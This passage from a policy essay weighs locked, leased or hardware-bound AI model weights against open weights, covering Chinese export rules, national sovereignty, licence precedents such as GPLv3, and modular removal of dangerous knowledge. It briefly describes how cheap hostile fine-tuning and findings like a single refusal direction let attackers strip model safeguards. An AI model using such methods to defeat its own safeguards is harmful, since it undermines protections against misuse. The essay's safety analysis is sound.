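The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open source or published papers, which should include models that people have already downloaded. But a new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, and publishing it might be the step that needs approval.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft also distinguishes transferring technology from providing access to a service, and would leave some digital services outside the controls on exporting large models. If the final rules keep this distinction, Chinese companies may find it easier to sell foreigners a hosted service than to publish weights. Their customers would then move from published weights, which best survive a cut-off order, to a hosted service,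 which fails within an hour of one. Locked weights would be hard to classify, because the foreign customer receives the file but can't read it.

People who follow Chinese policy disagree about how far Beijing will restrict open models. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring their public release. The think tank's October analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, presents the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful Chinese models are unlikely to remain free to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models but isn't doing so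 now.

There are good reasons to doubt that China will end open releases completely. The rules are still a draft, and the ministry calls the revision routine and not aimed at any country. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a closure since January 2025, yet open releases have continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July, after the ministry met with Moonshot's competitors. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes support for open weights as part of a national strategy, partly a hedge against American restrictions on computing. China would lose some of that protection if it ended open releases. The most likely outcome may be that China restricts only its best models.

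Many national projects depend on these decisions. An earlier edition of the CNAS index covered 50 national language-model projects, 40 of which disclosed how they were building their models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's co-authors, reports that 19 of the 40 started from an existing open model, 17 started from scratch, and 4 did both. By August, projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Uganda, were using Chinese models. But three-fifths of the foreign models that projects build on are American, and Meta's Llama is still the most common, so a decision by Meta to stop publishing weights could affect more projects than China's new rules.

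Locking the weights does not remove this danger, because the owner of a locked model can also stop selling new versions and can usually withdraw the old one.

### Is anyone independent anyway?

Sceptics reply that open weights give a country much less independence than advocates suggest. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically would only exchange one dependency for another. An article in Lawfare compares these models to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone networks. The models cost almost nothing but are useless without chips, software and services, and a country that gets those from the same supplier may find it hard to switch to another.

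Chips are the clearest example. American export controls on NVIDIA's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. They conclude that products sold as sovereign often rearrange a country's dependence on American companies without ending it, and that sovereignty is a matter of degree.

The sceptics are right that no country in this position is fully independent. But some kinds of dependence are much more dangerous than others because the loss comes faster, and a government can plan around a slow loss. If a supplier refuses to sell more chips, the old ones go on working for years. If a developer stops publishing new models, the ministry's tax service works as well as before, though it falls behind services that use newer models. If the owner of a leased model refuses to renew the key, the service stops when the lease ends, along with everything the ministry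 built on it.

A lock can also increase a country's dependence on chip suppliers. An open model can run on any chips with enough memory and suitable software. A locked model needs chips with the right hardware protections, which come mostly from three American companies, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. Some systems also need to contact the chip maker's attestation service before they start. A European developer could therefore sell a locked model to a European ministry and still leave the US government with a way to interrupt it.

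The value of a permanent copy depends on the job. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance distinguishes work for which "good enough" AI will do from work that needs the best models. A tax service could use the same open model for years, but a team defending a power grid against hackers needs newer models because the attackers' models keep improving. For that team, a new model on a lease might be more useful than a permanent copy of an old one.

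For that team, the sensible choice may be to lease the best locked model and keep an open one ready in case the lease ends. The Stanford memo predicts that countries will pursue a similar mix of foreign access and domestic fallback. For the fallback to be realistic, the team would need to run the open model regularly, on machines it already had, and know which tasks the model did badly.

### What each lock leaves a state

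Applied to the four parts of sovereignty, the arrangements compare as follows. The open download is included as a standard.

| Arrangement | Data under local law | Service against outsiders' wishes | Changes for local needs | Local skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-query authorisation | Partly, since the owner learns when people use the model | No | With the owner's tools, while permission lasts | Little |
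| Renewable lease | Yes, if the software exports nothing | Until the lease ends | With the owner's tools, until the lease ends | Some |
| Sealed offline copy | Yes | Yes, while the hardware lasts | With the tools supplied at delivery | Some |
| Open download | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most, though not how to train a large model from scratch |

Control over data is the part of sovereignty that a locked model preserves best. It requires only that prompts and answers stay on local machines and that no foreign company can be forced to hand them over. The model's owner can protect the weights without receiving prompts or answers, although some designs for per-query authorisation do send the owner the prompts.

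Whether service continues depends almost entirely on the design. Only a sealed offline copy protects it against an order that stays in force for a long time, while a lease protects it until the lease expires. A key holder outside the owner's country might make a lease safer, if the owner's government allowed the key to go there.

Any of the locks could allow a good deal of local adaptation. A ministry could probably use an adapter to make a model handle its country's language and tax law. It would have more difficulty making changes the owner disliked, such as removing a refusal that made sense in California but not in its own country's courts.

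Skill is harder to judge, since nobody seems to have measured how much engineers learn from locked and open models. Both would teach them some of the same skills, such as collecting good training data in their own language and testing the results. This knowledge, and usually the data, would still be useful after a cut-off. But engineers who can use only the owner's tools don't learn to compress a model, move it to different chips or repair the software that runs it. A country would need people with those skills if its supplier withdrew, and it would have to train them before that happened.

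## Whether advocates of open weights would accept a locked release

An advocate's view of a locked release depends a good deal on what they think it replaces. A hospital that used to send its records to an AI company's servers gains privacy by buying a locked copy of the model, and may gain some protection against a sudden withdrawal. The same lock leaves a university worse off if it built its research on the company's last open model, because it can't inspect the new model's weights, change them freely or share them.

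### The choice of baseline

Whether a locked release is an improvement depends on what the developer would do without the lock. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is worth 0 to a user when hosted, 6 when locked and 10 when open. Let *p* be the chance that a developer who couldn't lock the weights would publish them rather than only host the model. Without the lock, the model is worth 10*p* on average, so locking is an improvement only if *p* is below 0.6. Two people who agree on these values and on how the lock works will still disagree about locking if one puts *p* at 0.1 and the other at 0.8.

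For the best American models, *p* is probably low. Masnick notes that Anthropic had never published a model's weights as of July 2026. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025 but released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model two days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Meta had delayed its largest open model. For a developer like Moonshot, which published Kimi K3, *p* is much higher, and locking its next model would clearly hurt users.

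The option to lock weights could also lower *p*. A company that can only host a model or give it away may sometimes give it away, for instance to attract developers. If it can also sell locked copies, it may prefer that. An advocate could reasonably welcome a locked release of Claude but oppose one of Llama, and worry that the first would lead to the second.

New laws could also change what advocates compare a locked release to. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that opposes any ban on open models, predicted in July 2026 that the American government would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2. A locked copy might then be the only legal way to run a stronger model on one's own machines. Advocates would have more reason to accept it, but they might also fear that locks made the ban easier to defend.

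### Who would choose a locked model

Customers can already download strong open models such as Kimi K3, so a locked one has to offer something better. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general lag at about six months and predicts it will stay there.

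Of the locks, a sealed offline copy gives users the most independence, but it also loses its advantage over open models soonest. If open models lag the best model by six months, a sealed copy of that model would be ahead of them for about six months, or only a sixth of the hardware's life if that were three years. A lease that included new versions could keep the customer ahead throughout, but the owner could end it.

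Open models are also likely to be cheaper. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The owner of a locked model can decide who sells it and for how much.

Some customers would still choose a locked model. A bank's security team may need the best available model and be unable to send its data elsewhere. Other customers may distrust the main alternatives, since many of the best open models are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. Some organisations want a supplier to be responsible. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) reports that some of the companies and governments with specialised computers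 that the foundation consulted asked for systems that were not under their own control.

Few of these customers are advocates of open weights. Most researchers, hobbyists and small companies would have little reason to pay for a locked model when an open one is nearly as good. Locked models could therefore sell well even if nobody who signed July's letter accepted them.

### What advocates have said

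Few advocates seem to have stated publicly whether they would accept encrypted, expiring or hardware-bound weights, but advocates' general statements suggest that many would not. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters regard a developer's inability to revoke access as a strength. Astral Codex Ten, which is neutral about open weights overall, calls them the only way an AI can "truly be the user's property". It accepts that people could stay independent of AI companies in other ways, but describes those ways as fewer and harder.

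Some advocates think even open weights are not enough. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) argues that an organisation that relies on someone else's open models may be unable to make further progress if the developer stops publishing them. The weights alone don't let it rebuild the model with different training data or a different design. These advocates want the whole training recipe, so a locked release would be even further from what they want.

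The most direct statement on locks comes from Casper and colleagues, who study how to make open models safer. They write that a model locked to particular hardware is not an open-weight release in the traditional sense, because users can't run the full model independently. They discuss such locks only as a possible step before full release, and expect them to be useful for safety in niche applications at best. The special hardware might be too expensive for smaller developers.

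Some developers of open models already accept temporary limits on access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes stages that begin with limited access to a hosted model and can end with public weights. The company, which published the weights of its Inkling models, says that hosted fine-tuning "still captures most of the benefits of openness", although the provider can monitor customers and revoke their access. It sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in that view. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in similar stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, broader access followed, and the company published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations.

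These developers' conduct makes it fairly safe to infer that they would accept a lock that lasted a few months and ended in an open release. It is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a permanent lock. Thinking Machines does not promise that every model will reach the last stage, though it aims to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

### Free software on locked devices

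Programmers had a similar argument about locks twenty years ago. TiVo's video recorders ran Linux, the free operating-system kernel, but blocked modified versions of it, a practice that became known as "tivoization". Version 3 of the Free Software Foundation's General Public License (GPLv3) requires a company that sells a consumer device containing software under the licence, or supplies one on a long-term lease, to provide whatever keys or other information customers need to install their own versions.

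The foundation objects when a manufacturer can change the software in a device but denies that power to the buyer. It made an exception for software in permanent memory that nobody can change. That exception would cover the Taalas chips, which have a model built into the silicon, and might cover a sealed offline copy if its owner could never install anything new on it. It would not cover a renewable lease. None of these would count as free software without the freedom to study and modify the model, but the exception suggests that the foundation would find a lock less objectionable if the maker couldn't open it either.

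The GPLv3 rule covers products for individuals and households because the foundation thought those buyers had the least bargaining power. Most customers for locked models are organisations. However, the foundation says in the final text, published by its GNU software project, that it is ready "to extend this provision" if similar problems become substantial elsewhere.

Linux's maintainers declined to adopt GPLv3. In *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3*, Bottomley, Carvalho Chehab and colleagues (2006) objected to an earlier draft of the licence. They found media companies' attempts to control people's devices "deeply disturbing" but would not accept any licence that restricted how people used the software. They thought contributors with different and even competing aims could work together only because the existing licence let people use the software for any purpose. They also warned that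 the new rules kept covering harmless uses of encryption, and objected to the draft's provisions on patents and optional extra restrictions.

Torvalds (2006), who created Linux, wrote in an email that he disliked technical copy restrictions but that they had nothing to do with the kernel's licence. He wanted users of his code to share their changes, but left the design of the hardware to them. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, thinks much of the industry built around Linux might have moved to something else if the kernel had adopted GPLv3. In that case, developers would have kept more formal freedom, but fewer people would have used the kernel.

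As a precedent for accepting a lock to avoid losing users and funding, this supports locked weights less than it seems to. TiVo locked one device but left the program open, so the owner could still download the source code for Linux, change it and run it on another computer. The closest equivalent in AI is an open model on a phone that won't run modified versions, whereas with locked weights there is no readable copy anywhere else.

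The maintainers' reasons may even count against a locked model. They rejected restrictions on how people use software, and an owner who locks a model for safety does so mainly to restrict its use. Both sides of the GPLv3 dispute could therefore deny that locked weights are open, the foundation because users can't change them and the maintainers because the owner limits how people use them.

### A remote restriction and a web standard

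AI developers have already claimed a right to restrict open models remotely. In 2022 the developers of BLOOM, a language model, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, published weights under versions of a licence called OpenRAIL. The licence forbids a list of harmful uses and reserves the developer's right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks its terms.

Huge numbers of people adopted Stable Diffusion despite the clause, but that doesn't show that they would accept a lock. The weights were ordinary files that the developer had no way to switch off, and a legal right that nobody can enforce has little effect on users. The licence's list of forbidden uses was a more obvious obstacle for advocates of open source, since the Open Source Initiative requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose.

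Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, accepted copy protection on the web despite objecting to its design. It announced in 2014 that it would support Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard that lets a website play protected video through a closed component in the browser. It did so because its users would otherwise have had to watch films in other browsers. Mozilla ran the closed component inside an open-source container that limited what the component could do.

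The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, adopted the design in 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had proposed a compromise in which members would promise not to sue people who bypassed the protection for lawful purposes, such as security research. The consortium adopted the standard without that promise, and the foundation resigned.

Advocates of openness responded differently to the same lock, largely because their circumstances differed. Mozilla would have lost users by refusing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had no browser users to lose, was willing to tolerate the standard if researchers were safe from lawsuits. By analogy, companies that host open models might agree to sell locked ones if customers demanded them, while campaigners would first ask for guaranteed research access.

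### Techdirt's charge

In the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. He was responding to a July statement in which Dario Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is training a model on a better model's answers.

Masnick argues that testing would reveal a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and mainly harms cheaper competitors. He also worries that mandatory testing could become a costly formality that only the largest companies can afford, which would again leave the market to a few providers.

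The first argument leaves out Amodei's main reason. In his statement for Anthropic, he says he is most worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. Distillation helps Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. Tests for biological or cyber risks wouldn't address this worry. As for the second argument, Amodei supports recent proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which should reduce the burden on small developers. But a small company that trained a very capable model would still have to pay for the tests.

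Masnick wasn't writing about locks, but if he thinks tests and limits on distillation would take away what makes open models good, he would presumably object much more to a rule requiring developers to lock their weights. He would have less reason to object if Anthropic voluntarily sold a locked copy of a model that it would otherwise only host. But he might suspect that the company would later cite the locked copy as a reason to restrict open models.

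### Terms that might win consent

The owner of a locked model could offer better terms to people who distrust it. Each of the five terms below restores something the lock took from users, but makes the release somewhat less safe.

| Term | What users regain | What the owner can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent key holders | Continued use if the owner refuses or goes bankrupt | Withdraw a dangerous model quickly and alone |
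| Revocation only by court order | Protection from arbitrary decisions | Act before a judge has considered the case |
| Perpetual offline licence | Permanent and private use | Withdraw, monitor or repair copies remotely |
| Guaranteed research access | Much independent auditing and research | Choose who examines the model |
| Conversion to open weights on a set date | All four powers, after a delay | Control anything after that date |

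The owner can split control of the key among several organisations so that, for example, any three of five can renew a lease. The model would then stop only if at least three refused. If any two could renew the lease, four would have to refuse. A lower threshold protects customers better, but it also makes it easier for a few careless or corrupt key holders to keep a dangerous model running. The organisations should be in different countries so that no single government can give orders to all of them. The protected hardware should also let them approve a lease without ever seeing the decryption key, because three of them could otherwise unlock the weights for everyone.

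A customer might accept revocation if the owner first had to persuade an independent judge. In June 2026 Anthropic had to suspend its two models immediately after a government letter that gave few reasons. A rule requiring a court order would have forced officials to explain their reasons to a judge. But anyone who knew how to bypass the safeguards could have kept doing so during the hearing. The rule could therefore allow an emergency suspension of, say, three days that ended automatically unless a judge extended it.

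The lock itself would have to enforce this rule, because if the owner still issued every renewal, a government could order the owner to stop, whatever the contract said. Leases would have to renew automatically unless the hardware received a revocation signed by the court. A foreign customer might also ask which country's court would decide, because a judge in the owner's country might defer to that country's government on national security.

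A perpetual offline licence would give users a sealed copy of the model that they could run indefinitely. This would satisfy those who mainly fear being cut off, such as a ministry or a newspaper. Users couldn't retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the owner would keep more control than with an open release. But if someone found another way around the safeguards, the owner couldn't correct the copies already sold. Advocates who want to study, alter or share the model would gain almost nothing.

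Academics would probably ask for research access first. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own, but accepts that the safety arguments have some merit. He compares strict control of models to locking a pistol in a cabinet, and loose control to leaving it on a table.

Thinking Machines gives examples of the work researchers would want to do. By studying open weights, researchers found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses a request, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Such findings help developers build better safeguards, but they also help attackers remove the current ones. A guarantee that researchers could publish their results would therefore carry some safety risk, but without it an owner could approve the experiments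 and then suppress the results.

The owner of a locked model could promise to make it open on a set date. Some software companies make a similar promise by using the Business Source License, which limits commercial use of their code at first and converts each version to an open-source licence within four years. An independent organisation would have to hold the model's readable weights or the key, in case the owner changed its mind or went bankrupt. That organisation would be a target for thieves.

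The longer the delay, the less users gain. If open models are about six months behind, a model that opens after four years will be useful mainly to researchers who want to repeat old experiments. One that opens after a year might still be worth using for ordinary work.

A delay also reduces the added risk in many cases. By the time the weights became public, other open models might have the same dangerous abilities, and society would have had time to prepare. But this assumes that other developers have released similar models. If they had all held back models that could help someone make a bioweapon, an automatic conversion to open weights might make the first such model available to everyone.

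The owner of a locked model could make its conversion to open weights depend on a safety test. The Manhattan Institute suggests something similar without locks. AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security, and under the institute's proposal they would in return have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute wants a schedule because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so software developers can't plan around them. A test would make scheduled releases safer but their timing less certain, and advocates would want to know who could postpone a release and for how long.

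Of the five terms, conversion would probably win over the most advocates, because it's the only one that ends with a model they would call open. The Free Software Foundation would presumably still object to the years before conversion. Practical users might value a perpetual offline licence more, since they could rely on it from the first day.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer worried mainly about misuse could instead publish weights that lack the most dangerous knowledge. Users would have all four powers and would not need a key that someone could withhold.

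The simplest method is to filter the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* did. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open models, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. They add that researchers still don't know which training documents lead to which abilities. However, Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding suitable training data.

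Filtering also produces a single model for everyone. If a vaccine laboratory needs the missing knowledge, the developer has to train a second model, which is extremely expensive for a leading one. Anthropic and the software company AE Studio have tested a way to avoid this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it works:

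1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject.
2. When the model reads ordinary text, its general weights learn as usual.
3. When it reads about virology, for example, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but the module does most or all of the learning.
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and most of the knowledge goes with it.

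The team trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the ability nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and withstood hostile fine-tuning about as well. General performance stayed close to normal. When the team instead used an "unlearning" method to suppress the knowledge after training, fine-tuning restored nearly all of it.

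One training run produces 16 versions of the model, because each of the four modules can be on or off. The method worked at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It was also more robust than filtering when the team removed the subject labels from half of the training data, because knowledge from unlabelled text still tended to collect in the right module.

These results are preliminary. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The team measured how well the models predicted text, which is easier to test than whether someone could use them to do harm. It also hasn't worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

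If the method works on large models, a developer could publish the general weights and give the virology module only to approved laboratories. Amodei mentioned the research in July as a promising way to make open models safer. AE Studio's newsletter reports an argument for going further and building the world's most capable open-weight model in America, with its dangerous abilities removed before release.

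This would also make a lock much less intrusive. A vaccine laboratory could run the virology module inside protected hardware, while everyone else used the rest of the model freely. However, the module would have to stay secret, because anyone who obtained a copy could add it to the published weights and have the complete model.

Removing knowledge from a model suits biology better than computer security. The signatories of July's letter want defenders to have models as capable as those attackers use. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, an open model without its cybersecurity module would probably have been little use. Advocates might therefore accept a model that lacks its virology module but object to one that lacks its cybersecurity module.

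### Readable weights for a few people

A developer could also give ordinary, readable weights to a limited group. Tse and colleagues suggest controlled downloads for approved users as one option for models too risky to release fully. Toh and Jain would let registered users download some models below the most advanced level, with stricter identity checks for more capable models. They would keep the most advanced models off people's own machines and offer them only through hosted or other structured access, with records of who used them.

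If only approved researchers could download the weights, they would have nearly everything that open weights give them, including the freedom to try an experiment without explaining it to the owner. They couldn't share the model with critics who lacked approval, and a student or an activist might never get it. Özcan and colleagues would make each model's openness depend on its demonstrated safety. Advocates who want openness for everyone would see a restricted download as a privilege, but researchers might well prefer it to a locked release.

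The main danger is a leak, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n* for *n* recipients, or about 10% for ten recipients and 63% for a hundred. These numbers are only illustrative, but the risk grows with the number of recipients, so controlled downloads suit a few research groups better than thousands of businesses.

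A working lock can protect far more copies. The owner of a dangerous model could sell locked copies to businesses and give readable weights to a few laboratories with good security. Most of the businesses would not need to read the weights, and the laboratories could do the research that a lock makes difficult. Outsiders who wanted to check the laboratories' work would still have to ask the owner for a readable copy.
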